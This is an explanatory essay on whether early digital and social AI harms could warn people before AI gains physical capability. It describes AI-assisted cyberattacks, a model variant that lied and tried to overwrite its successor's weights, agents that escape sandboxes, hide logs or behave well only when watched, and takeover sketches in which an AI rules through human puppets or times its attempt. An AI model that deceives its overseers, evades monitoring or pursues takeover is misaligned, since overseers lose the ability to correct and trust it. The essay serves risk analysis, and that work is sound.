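# Early digital and social AI harms as warning shots before physical danger

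## The argument and the terms it uses

In AI safety, a warning shot is an event, short of catastrophe, that gives people strong reason to expect a much worse event and time to act. People look for warning shots in AI because the technology has developed unevenly. AI systems can already break into computers, run frauds and change people's minds, but they are less capable in the physical world (roboticists know an older form of this pattern as Moravec's paradox). The first serious harms should therefore be digital or social. A digital harm is damage through computers and networks, such as intrusion, data theft or extortion. A social harm comes from deceiving, persuading or emotionally influencing people, and includes fraud. A system that threatened humanity would probably also need physical capability, meaning the power to act on the material world through machines or through people it asks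 or pays to act for it.

Optimists find this order of events reassuring because they expect the early harms to expose dangerous systems while those systems are still weak in the physical world, and they expect governments to use that time to respond. Pessimists think the public may get used to the harms, or that the harms may bring in money and influence that are later used to acquire the physical capability the systems lack. The dispute became much less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that use tools to complete multi-step tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

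### The optimists' chain of claims

People tend to state the optimistic case in one breath. The author of *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, who once took it for granted and now doubts it, put it roughly this way: there will be some warning shot, politicians will wake up, and they will legislate before it is too late. Spelled out, that is four claims:

1. Misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue ends their developers and users did not intend, will cause digital and social harms before any of them has the physical capability for a catastrophe.
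2. Those harms will show people that the systems are misaligned.
3. People will respond with rules strong enough to matter.
4. The rules will take effect before physically capable systems exist.

The conclusion depends on all four claims, which concern order, evidence, response and timing. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give all four together a chance of 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 60% each, the chance is 13%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they help explain how two people who differ mildly about each claim can disagree sharply about whether to relax.

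The reasoning is older than the terms now used for it. In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord compared fast and slow "takeoffs", meaning transitions from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff might take days or months, and a slow one years or decades. They argued that a slow takeoff would give safety researchers a much better look at the threat, which could make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society, perhaps to the level of concern about climate change, and the total amount of safety work might grow by a factor of hundreds. Although they were thinking more about research and public support than about law, both arguments hold that visible progress short of disaster gives people time, and that people use it well. In the present version, the lag between digital and physical capability takes the place of the slow takeoff.

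### Two replies

Normalization happens when people come to treat repeated harms or rule-breaking as ordinary. Pessimists who stress it can grant that the harms come early and even that they are revealing, but they deny the claim about response. In *The Lemoine Effect*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, others rightly dismiss it, and people keep dismissing it after the technology has improved enough to deserve the alarm. They name the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom many people ridiculed for saying that the company's chatbot was sentient.

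A little arithmetic shows what is at stake here. Suppose each early harm has a one-in-ten chance of bringing serious rules, whatever came before it. Ten harms then bring rules with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65%, and with enough harms the rules become nearly certain. Now suppose instead that every harm that passes without a response halves the chance at the next one. The total then never climbs above about 19%, however many harms follow. An optimist who says "there will be lots of warning shots" has something like the constant chance in mind, and normalization is a reason to doubt that it stays constant. (Later harms may also be worse than earlier ones, which would push the chance back up.)

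The other reply is about timing. The optimists assume that progress in robotics will determine when AI systems gain physical capability, but a system that is good at digital and social work can earn, steal or persuade its way to physical means. In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gave an early account of how this might happen. Influence-seeking systems, he wrote, would at first gain influence by being useful and looking as harmless as possible. They might sell services that make money for themselves and their owners, or give sensible policy advice so that people consult them more. This possibility also casts doubt on the claim about evidence, because a system that prospers by being helpful causes no early harm for anyone to notice.

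Accounts of how an AI would turn influence into machinery are more speculative. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum discussion, includes a sketch in which an AI rules a country through human puppets and builds up robots there. It builds quickly and at first in secret, because it is most vulnerable to attack during this stage. An AI might also use robots that already exist. The research organisation RAND warns policymakers that millions of robots in ordinary use could be one software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries, though it also expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. If RAND's warning is right, the interval between digital and physical danger could be short even if the AI never built or bought a robot.

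Yudkowsky and Soares are the best-known pessimists today. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), whose authors want a halt to frontier AI development, concludes that quite plausibly no warning shot will produce an adequate response. The optimistic view seems to appear mostly in conversation and forum posts, where people more often voice it as a hope than defend it at length. A number of writers take a middle position, that warning shots will help only if people have prepared for them.

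### From fire alarms to warning shots

The modern debate goes back to an essay about a related idea. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) asked whether some event would make it clear to everyone that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, was close. He started from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in questionnaires while smoke seeped into the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke. In later variations, students sitting alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

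In Yudkowsky's reading, people in the smoky room fear looking foolish more than wasting effort. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it works because it creates common knowledge. Everybody knows that everybody heard it, so leaving becomes socially safe. He argued that AGI would have no such alarm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) and quoted the essay's warning that people who wait will, in the average case, not act "until after it's essentially over".

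A fire alarm in this sense indicates how near a technology is, while a warning shot indicates how dangerous it is. AISafety.info's *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a possible fire alarm, if people had agreed beforehand on what the medal would mean. Its example of a typical warning shot is an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. Yudkowsky's point about embarrassment also applies to warning shots. An incident could privately convince many officials and still change nothing, because each of them is watching the others for a reaction.

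AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term's first use in AI safety to Christiano's essay, published on March 17, 2019. The essay uses the term without defining it. Christiano thought that society might not respond until it had "a clear warning shot", and that if people were good at catching small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one. Competent day-to-day safety work could therefore prevent the failures that optimists are counting on as evidence.

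The phrase was already in use for other dangers, though Christiano may well have been the first to apply it to AI failures. In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), Nick Beckstead considered whether a catastrophe that civilization survived might act as a warning shot and lead to better preparation for an even larger one. He was unconvinced, because people draw lessons that are too specific. He noted that the 1918 influenza pandemic still features in arguments for biosecurity but did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. His objection applies just as well to AI, since a wave of AI-run fraud might teach people only about fraud.

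### How much a warning shot has to achieve

In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* (March 26, 2020), Daniel Kokotajlo defined a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the relevant people, such as governments and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk from AI. By "substantial" he meant that more than 50% of those who had been sceptical or dismissive would change their minds. His example was an AI about as clever as a very clever politician that tries to take over the world and takes over North Korea before somebody stops it.

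Kokotajlo did not expect such a warning shot. He thought there was only a narrow range of ability between systems too stupid to do frightening damage and systems too clever to fail, and that an AI in that range would probably realise this and wait. He gave about a 5% chance to the most likely exception, an AI that has little to gain from waiting and acts despite a low chance of success.

One respondent thought the bar was far too high, since even COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning about pandemics that could end civilization. The same respondent expected many lesser failures, such as AI employees embezzling funds, AI assistants threatening and manipulating their users, and AI soldiers deserting. These would convince most people that there was a serious problem. Developers would gradually eliminate the clumsy kinds of misbehaviour, but the patient, treacherous kind would remain.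 Whether the earlier failures had served as a warning about that kind would depend "entirely on how much people are willing to generalize".

Kokotajlo conceded that an event that persuaded, say, 10% of sceptics was worth considering, and that embezzlement and similar acts could do so. He still thought that persuading 50% would take something close to an attempted takeover, because sceptics would dismiss an embezzler as an isolated case. He also accepted that his definition had been unfair in counting only single events, since a series of minor ones could persuade just as many people and was much more likely.

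There is also a statistical argument against the narrow band. Suppose 1,000 scheming systems each need ten years of preparation to win, and each estimates that time for itself, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of two years. Most of the estimates are decent, but the first system to move is the one with the lowest estimate. The lowest of 1,000 estimates is on average about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean, so that system moves after roughly three and a half years and fails. With only three systems, the first attempt comes after a little over eight years, which leaves a much smaller window for a failed attempt. The model assumes that the systems act independently and that none of them can quietly suppress the hasty ones, but it shows that the number of schemers matters as well as their average skill.

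Other definitions are stricter. One that circulates in the same forums counts an event as a convincing warning shot only if more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development afterward. EA Forum's *Warning shot* reserves the term for a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers existential risk by raising concern. An AI caught trying to escape before it did any damage could meet Kokotajlo's 10% test but not the EA Forum's definition. Much of the disagreement over whether warning shots "will happen" comes from people having different events in mind.

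Definitions based on persuasion are also circular. The essayist Gwern, in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, calls the term "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If a warning shot is whatever convinces people, then it is trivially true that warning shots convince people, and anyone who remains unconvinced can say that none has happened yet. The definition at the start of this section avoids this problem because an event qualifies if it gives people strong reason to expect something worse, even if everyone ignores it. The strength of the evidence and people's response to it can then be judged separately.

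*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists what would make people respond to an event. The event should be likely, come early enough, and be something people can blame on AI. It should also be visceral, sudden and unexpected, and it should turn people against further AI development instead of making them want more of it. Somebody also needs to have a workable policy ready.

### Misuse and misalignment

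The claim about evidence concerns misaligned systems, but many AI harms involve no misalignment. In misuse, a person uses an AI system to do harm and the system does what that person wants. One example is the cyber operation that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, partly disrupted in 2025. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* recounts that the attackers used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, and that an AI agent carried out most of the work on its own. The agent was still pursuing the attackers' goals. As an example of misalignment, If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* describes a variant of OpenAI's o1 model that, without direction from any attacker, lied and tried to overwrite the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its successor.

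Misuse and misalignment call for different rules. Screening users, catching criminals and strengthening defences address misuse, but a misaligned system could evade all of these measures. Misuse can even become an argument for building more capable AI. After the 2025 operation, Anthropic argued that it should keep releasing such models because the abilities that help attackers also make Claude crucial for cyber defence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar argument after a far worse event. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, they suggest, the laboratories might say that the danger had always been AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence.

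They do allow for an exception, and they cite a precedent. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an excuse. A disaster caused by misuse, or by a fairly stupid AI, could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence, provided that people in several governments already wanted a ban and had prepared it.

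## Why digital and social harms are expected first

The first claim in the optimists' argument, that digital and social harms will come before physical ones, draws on Moravec's paradox, which roboticists noticed decades before chatbots. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. The usual example is chess, where physically moving a piece is harder for a machine than choosing a move that beats a grandmaster.

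Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been sensing and moving for something like a billion years, so natural selection has had time to make people so good at both that they don't notice the difficulty. Abstract thought is perhaps 100,000 years old, and humans are still clumsy at it, so their performance is easier for a machine to match.

This explanation fits digital harms better than social ones. Judging other people's motives is also an ancient skill, so by Moravec's reasoning machines should find it hard to charm or deceive anyone. But chatbots are good at conversation, which suggests that a skill's evolutionary age only partly explains how hard it is for machines.

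The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that the paradox has no predictive power. Plenty of tasks are easy for both people and machines (tic-tac-toe) or hard for both (predicting stock prices), but researchers find these dull and rarely discuss them. They discuss the tasks on which people and machines differ, so within that selection human difficulty and machine difficulty look like opposites. Narayanan adds that people used to cite computer vision as an example of the paradox, until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012. The scientific ideas behind that breakthrough mostly dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out. On this view, people shouldn't feel safe from robots just because robotics is considered a "hard problem".

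Narayanan seems right that the paradox can't support a forecast by itself, but there are more ordinary reasons to expect digital and social harms before physical ones.

### Data, practice, copies and reach

Language models learned from text and code people had already written. Nobody has kept a comparable record of what hands do and feel. In *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg converts the words and images used to train large models into human time and gets roughly 100,000 years. Some warehouses in China and the United States now pay people to produce training data for robots, but Goldberg has pointed out that eight hours of this tedious work yields only eight hours of data (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*).

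Rough arithmetic shows how slow that is. If the 100,000 years are round-the-clock years, they equal about 876 million hours, and 100,000 people each recording 2,000 hours a year would need more than four years to produce them. A million robots recording 20 hours a day would need about six weeks. Nobody knows whether robots need as many hours as language models did, and repeated footage of the same warehouse aisle is less useful than varied footage. Still, the shortage could end abruptly once enough robots are at work. Goldberg discusses collecting data from robots in commercial use as one of the remedies.

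Data also explains the social harms better than evolution does. People have written down an enormous amount of persuasion, flattery and lying.

Practice is also easier on a computer. A program can write code, run it and check within seconds whether it works, and thousands of copies can do this at once. A robot practises in real time and breaks things. Simulation helps, but *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, found that training in simulation carries over to the real world more reliably for moving around than for handling objects.

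Digital attackers can also fail much more often than robots and still succeed. If a scam fools 1% of the people who receive it and 500 people receive it, the chance of at least one victim is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is over 99%. If a robot gets each movement right 99% of the time and a job takes 500 movements, the chance of finishing without a slip is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is under 1%. Both figures are too extreme, because real robots recover from some slips and people who receive the same scam may warn each other. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that at 99% reliability, a machine that makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

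An extra copy of a model also needs only the computing power to run it, while somebody has to build every extra robot. Rivière and Denain list humanoid robots at prices from $13,500 to $130,000. Software can contact people and computers anywhere through the internet, but a robot has to be physically present, and the best four-legged robots run for about two hours before they need charging.

These considerations imply a more detailed order than "digital, then physical". Scams and manipulation should come first, since they need only fluent text and a few readers who believe it. Computer break-ins should follow, because they take a longer series of technical steps, though failed attempts are still easy to repeat. Next should come damage to machinery already connected to a computer, and then harm from machines that only need to travel from one place to another. Robots that can handle unfamiliar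 objects as well as a mechanic does should arrive last.

### The gap in late 2026

AI systems can now carry out most of a cyberattack, and sometimes all of it. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, Claude Code automated 80–90% of the work in the 2025 operation that Anthropic acted against. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described an extortion group whose attacks appeared to be fully automated, the first such case on record. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, observes that virtually all the visible progress in AI has been in work that can be done on a computer, and that robotics has no equivalent of ChatGPT that an ordinary person could try.

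People outside the robotics companies therefore have to judge from demonstration videos, which Newman considers a poor guide. A video may show the one success in a hundred attempts. Rivière and Denain tried to address this problem by checking the evidence on fourteen specific tasks for autonomous robots.

| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Commercial production | Picking and placing varied warehouse items; underwater inspection |
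| Pilot projects | Delivering food; carrying a person through a large building |
| Works in the laboratory | Handling parcels on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting keys and other small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

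The robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain don't think speed is the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. They are more concerned that there is little evidence that a robot trained on a task in one setting can do it in another. For example, one company's robot could open a door lock with a key, but it seemed to have been trained on that particular lock. The average success rate across the company's series of similar tasks was about 52%.

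Robots are limited partly by their hands. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, according to Newman. Some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robotic fingertip, but none has made them durable enough for heavy use.

eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* presents two widely reported results from Stanford's AI Index as a contrast between laboratory and home performance. The success rate was 89.4% on a benchmark of controlled tasks, while the full success rate was 12.4% on one built around 1,000 realistic household activities. But the household benchmark is also a simulation, according to *winning behavior 1k challenge*, the report of the team that won its 2025 competition. That team scored 26%, with partial credit, on 50 long tasks. The two numbers therefore compare short tasks with long ones, and tasks in a real kitchen could well be harder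 than either.

Much of this evidence is already going out of date. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) released one model that plans robot tasks lasting several minutes and another that can adapt to an unfamiliar robot body with a few hours of data. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a further model in November, with better dexterity and reliability.

General-purpose models have begun to run robots, which is more awkward for the optimists. Rachman and colleagues call this ability astonishing. *刚被判“死刑”的具身模型，被谷歌救了？* (易, 2026), published in the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, describes robotics researchers wondering whether Claude Fable 5.2 and models like it would make purpose-built robot models obsolete. There is now a standard test, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), in which language models control a simulated humanoid on ten household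 and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempts it in ten new scenes. If general models turn out to be good at this, digital progress will directly shorten the lag in robotics, and it will be a mistake to treat the two as separate.

Investors have also put nearly $12 billion into humanoid start-ups so far in 2026, more than double the record set in all of 2025, according to Lichtenberg. Oana Jinga, a co-founder of the warehouse-robot company Dexory, told Lichtenberg that AI for the physical world is still "lagging massively behind" because it lacks data. Dexory sells such data, so Jinga has a reason to stress the shortage, but the independent evidence also points to one.

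Forecasts of when robots will enter daily life have shortened quickly. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, recently recalled doubting three years ago that it would happen in Tan's lifetime. Two years ago Tan's estimate was perhaps ten years, and now it is five to ten.

Even after a breakthrough, robots would take time to spread. Narayanan notes that factories took 40 years to replace steam with electricity, and that Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. About 5 million industrial robots are in use, most of them built for a single repetitive job. There are still very few humanoids. Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub. One forecast for the full year is around 82,000, but reaching it would require fourth-quarter shipments almost three times as large as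 the third quarter's.

### Machinery that is already online

A digital attack doesn't need a robot to have a physical effect, because the owners of power stations, waterworks and factories have connected their equipment to computers. In 2015 attackers broke into the systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 230,000 people for a few hours. In 2016 another attack briefly took a substation outside Kyiv offline. The attackers had meant to do longer-lasting damage and failed. Both attacks predate capable AI agents, so this route to physical harm is older than the systems that people now worry about. (An attack may not even have to reach the industrial equipment: the one on Colonial Pipeline in 2021 caused fuel shortages without touching the pipeline's controls.)

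Unfamiliarity has helped protect such equipment. A thief who breaks into a utility's office network may not know which server leads to the pumps. A breach in Mexico suggests that AI is weakening this protection. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an intrusion at the water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area, part of a wider hack of Mexican government agencies. In January 2026 a still unidentified attacker got into the utility's office network and used Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server that linked the offices to the industrial control systems. It identified the server's purpose, rated it a valuable target, worked out a possible way in and tried it. The attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever reached the control systems.

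The attacker had not told the AI to look for industrial systems, as WaterISAC confirmed in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice to water utilities published the day after Dragos's report in May. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* concludes that Claude "recklessly seeded a cyber-physical attack".

That conclusion describes the danger fairly, but it could mislead people about the cause. The attacker had set Claude to survey a hacked network, and picking out the most valuable things on it was part of that task. This was misuse in which Claude showed initiative on a criminal's behalf, and it is little evidence of whether Claude had goals of its own. The expertise Claude provided is more worrying. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker knew much about industrial systems, and Claude supplied the missing knowledge within hours. An operation that began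 as data theft moved toward a city's water supply without any person having planned it.

Dragos also found, reassuringly, that the models added no new ability to attack industrial equipment, and it had not seen AI disrupt infrastructure on its own in any real investigation. These findings deserve some weight because Dragos sells protection for industrial networks and has little to gain from playing down the threat. But they date from May 2026 and concern models available the previous winter. In July a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, but nobody has confirmed that AI played a part.

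### Human hands

An AI system without a body can get physical tasks done by asking, deceiving or hiring people. This avoids most of the obstacles in robotics, because a human worker can already use their hands and find the light switch in an unfamiliar building, without 100,000 years of training data. The AI needs skill in planning and persuasion, which AI systems developed early.

An AI that relies on human helpers runs the risk that one of them will report it. If each helper independently has a 2% chance of reporting something odd, a plan with 50 helpers stays secret with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With 200 helpers, the chance falls below 2%. Secrecy would be more likely if the tasks looked innocent, and much less likely if helpers had to do something obviously terrible. Human helpers are therefore a weak substitute for a robot workforce when the work is large and plainly hostile,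 but an adequate one when a few people can do it.

Biological weapons are the main worry in this view. AI systems can already enable more people to do dangerous work with pathogens. That work requires a laboratory and someone willing to follow instructions, so progress in humanoid robots makes almost no difference to it.

### Robots at war

The war in Ukraine is the clearest exception to the idea that physical capability comes late. Small drones have been hunting individual people there since at least 2024. Ukrainian forces have carried out assaults using only robots, and in some of these Russian soldiers surrendered to the machines. In April 2026, Ukrainian forces captured a position using only uncrewed vehicles. Ukraine's General Staff says ground robots and similar machines have cut its casualties by up to 30%.

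These machines have little to do with general-purpose AI agents, since people choose their objectives and usually steer them. Rivière and Denain largely explain why robots can capture a trench but can't assemble a bookshelf. Robots are good at getting around because an error of ten centimetres seldom matters when crossing a room, though it ruins an attempt to pick up a glass. A flying weapon mainly has to get to a location. Destruction is also more forgiving than useful work, since an army can lose many drones and still count the attack a success. The earlier calculation, in which a robot that was 99% reliable at each step would almost certainly fail a 500-step job, doesn't apply to a machine that has to succeed only once.

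The household tasks that dominate robotics benchmarks are a poor measure of how dangerous robots are. There could be many machines able to kill people even if no robot could cook pasta. Whether an AI system could control those machines depends mostly on access, meaning who writes their software, who can change it and who gives the orders. AI could also write better software for the drones that armies already own, which would turn a digital skill into a physical capability without any new hardware.

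### Which dangers the lag delays

The lag in robotics offers the most protection against an AI system trying to operate without people. Such a system would have to keep power stations running, repair its own machines and replace its chips. These tasks require skilled work with unfamiliar objects in untidy places, which is where robots are weakest. If Tan's estimate of five to ten years for useful robots in daily life is about right, a self-sufficient robot industry will presumably take longer, unless AI greatly speeds up the engineering. An AI that planned to keep running after its human maintainers were gone would have good reason to wait, and the optimists can reasonably hope that many digital and social harms will give warning in the meantime.

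The lag offers much less protection against an attacker who doesn't care what happens afterwards. A terrorist, or a misaligned system that acts without regard for its own power supply, could attack a grid, help somebody make a pathogen or misdirect weapons that already exist. Scams and computer intrusions will still be far more common than any of these, because they are cheap and easy to repeat. But no technical barrier prevents a physical attack from succeeding before people have seen a long run of scams and intrusions.

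A system that seeks control but leaves people to run the machinery falls between these cases. It would need robots only if people stopped cooperating, so digital and social skills would be enough for much of its rise.

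## What an early harm can show about a system's goals

Early harms support the optimists' case only if people can learn from them what AI systems are trying to do. AI scams could spread for years before any capable robot exists without revealing whether the systems behind them are misaligned. An incident is evidence of misalignment only to the extent that it would be more likely if the systems were misaligned than if they were not.

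### Bayes' rule and three incidents

Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. To take account of new evidence, multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if misaligned ÷ chance of the evidence if not)

Suppose someone starts with a 1% probability that AI systems of a certain kind are seriously misaligned, meaning that they would pursue unintended ends even when people tried to stop them. This person then reads about a fraud in which a criminal used an AI imitation of an executive's face and voice to make an employee transfer money. The software did what the criminal wanted, which is about as likely if such systems are misaligned as if they aren't, so the probability stays at about 1%.

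An agent's escape from its sandbox (an isolated computing environment meant to contain its actions) is slightly more informative. A system with goals of its own might break out, but so might one that was trying to finish a task and treated the barrier as a bug to work around. If such an escape has a 60% chance of happening in a given year when systems are seriously misaligned, and a 30% chance when they aren't, then seeing one doubles the odds of serious misalignment from 1:99 to 2:99, a probability of about 2%.

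Now suppose investigators discover that an agent deleted logs, lied to its supervisors and followed the rules only when it had reason to think somebody was watching. This concealment has fewer innocent explanations. If the chances are 20% and 1%, the ratio is 20, and the probability rises to about 17%.

| Incident | Illustrative ratio | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake fraud | 1 | 1% | 10% |
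| Ambiguous escape | 2 | 2% | 18% |
| Clear case of concealed intent | 20 | 17% | 69% |

The ratios are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often misaligned systems do these things. But the last column helps explain how one reasonable person can stay fairly calm about an incident that convinces another there is probably a serious problem.

The ratio for an escape also depends on what investigators learn afterwards. They can run the same agent again with a clearer prohibition, with no reward for finishing the task, or with no sign that anyone is monitoring it. If the escapes stop once the prohibition is clear, the likely cause is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. If the agent keeps escaping and takes more care to hide it, the ratio should go up a lot. Being able to repeat the event under different conditions is an advantage of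 digital harms as evidence, since investigators can't do this with a human suspect.

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence. Four independent incidents, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 16, which would raise a probability of 1% to about 14%. The incidents have to be independent, though. If four agents escape through the same hole in the same sandbox, the last three escapes add very little evidence.

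### What sceptics expected to change their minds

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who doubted that AI threatened humanity's existence and 11 who were worried about it, for the study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, and the median worried participant at 25%. Over eight weeks the participants debated, proposed events that might happen by 2030, and estimated how each event would change their forecasts.

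The disagreement was expected to narrow most if METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation concluded that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median sceptic said this would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to only 1%. That is a likelihood ratio of about 10, halfway between "ambiguous" and "clear" in the example above.

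This comparison is loose for two reasons. The test measured abilities, and a model that can avoid shutdown may have no goal that would lead it to do so. The sceptics were also forecasting catastrophe, not misalignment. A person could become certain that AI systems were misaligned and still think catastrophe unlikely, because people would respond. One of the sceptics said that a positive result would probably lead people to work harder on alignment and guardrails.

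The sceptics gave the positive result only a 1% chance by 2030. Combined with their other answers, this implies that even if AI does cause a catastrophe by 2100, there is only about a 10% chance that the test will have given this warning by 2030 (0.01 × 0.01 ÷ 0.001 = 0.1). The calculation is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people, but it suggests that the sceptics didn't expect an early warning. They thought most of any danger lay much further off.

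Digital harm alone would barely have changed either group's forecast. In one hypothetical scenario, at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks before 2030 relied on AI, and a security breach killed or injured at least 100 people. The median sceptic's forecast was 0.12% if this happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The worried group's was 21% either way. But if investigators found that an AI had swung a democratic election on its own initiative, the median sceptic would have raised their forecast to about 1%. This difference is roughly what Bayes' rule recommends, because an attack that people direct is weak evidence about an AI's goals, however much damage it does.

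Some of the worried participants said a positive test result would make them *less* worried, because it would mean evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time. Others thought it would mean dangerous AI was closer. The group's median forecast was 25%, and a positive result did not change it. The median fell to about 23% if nobody had found these abilities by 2030. Most of the expected agreement therefore came from worried people becoming less worried after a negative result, not from sceptics becoming alarmed.

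I would be wrong to lean hard on any one of these numbers.

The median sceptic said 0.25% when given ten minutes on nearly the same question about the test, and 1% in the longer exercise, which took about an hour. There were only 11 sceptics, and people are not always good at predicting their own reactions.

Rosenberg and colleagues point out that anyone's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone who puts the probability of misalignment at 0.1% therefore can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later moving above 1%. In the worked example, someone who starts at 1% can give a clear case of concealed intent at most a 6% chance of appearing. An optimist who thinks misalignment is unlikely can therefore promise only that convincing warnings will probably appear if the systems are misaligned.

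### Accidents as specimens

Early harms could also help even if they persuade no sceptics. Airlines already want to avoid crashes, but investigations teach them what caused a crash. An AI accident might likewise give engineers a detailed failure they can reproduce and use to test remedies, which is hard to get from theory alone.

If Anyone Builds It uses Apollo 1 to show how well engineers can learn from an early failure. In 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the mission's three astronauts. Engineers concluded that it probably started at a silver-plated copper wire close to a leaky coolant line, after a moving door had worn away the wire's insulation. Pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin made the fire worse. NASA changed its methods, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded.

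In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI used a related argument to defend "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing gradually stronger systems. It argued that developers learn things from real use that they can't learn in a laboratory, and that gradual releases give the public and governments time to adapt. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access to its models, but the argument can still be right, since people do find uses and abuses that no test team thought of.

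Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, found that if regulators can discover AI's harms only by watching it in real use, society should generally adopt it sooner so that regulators learn of the harms sooner. The case is stronger if people can reverse the adoption. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of this work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess without real use. Gans accepts that some consequences of AI may be difficult to undo, but in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) he recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

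*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) reaches the more cautious conclusion that the best policy is to adopt a technology slowly at first and speed up later. In its model, society learns about the danger over time, and industries that have adopted the technology may be unable to abandon it after a disaster. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster improvement in the technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because there is more to lose by spreading it before finding out whether it is safe.

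The two models differ mainly in whether people learn by using the technology or by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. They prove that the regulator can get the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the technology may grow in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. Their model also allows later information to change the meaning of earlier signals. An AI incident that looks like a harmless bug today could look different after a few more years of research.

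A toy calculation shows where small experiments help. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case full deployment is worth 10, and a 10% chance of being unsafe, in which case full deployment is worth −50. Deploying it everywhere at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. Now suppose a trial at a tenth of the scale reveals whether the technology is safe and, if it isn't, does a tenth of the damage. If full deployment goes ahead only when the trial shows the technology is safe, the average value rises to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, ignoring the delay.

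The trial's value falls back to 4 if even a small trial can cause the whole loss, or if the unsafe technology behaves well in the trial and does its damage after full deployment. Most technologies can't behave well on purpose, and none of these economic models includes one that can.

### When fewer failures are not good news

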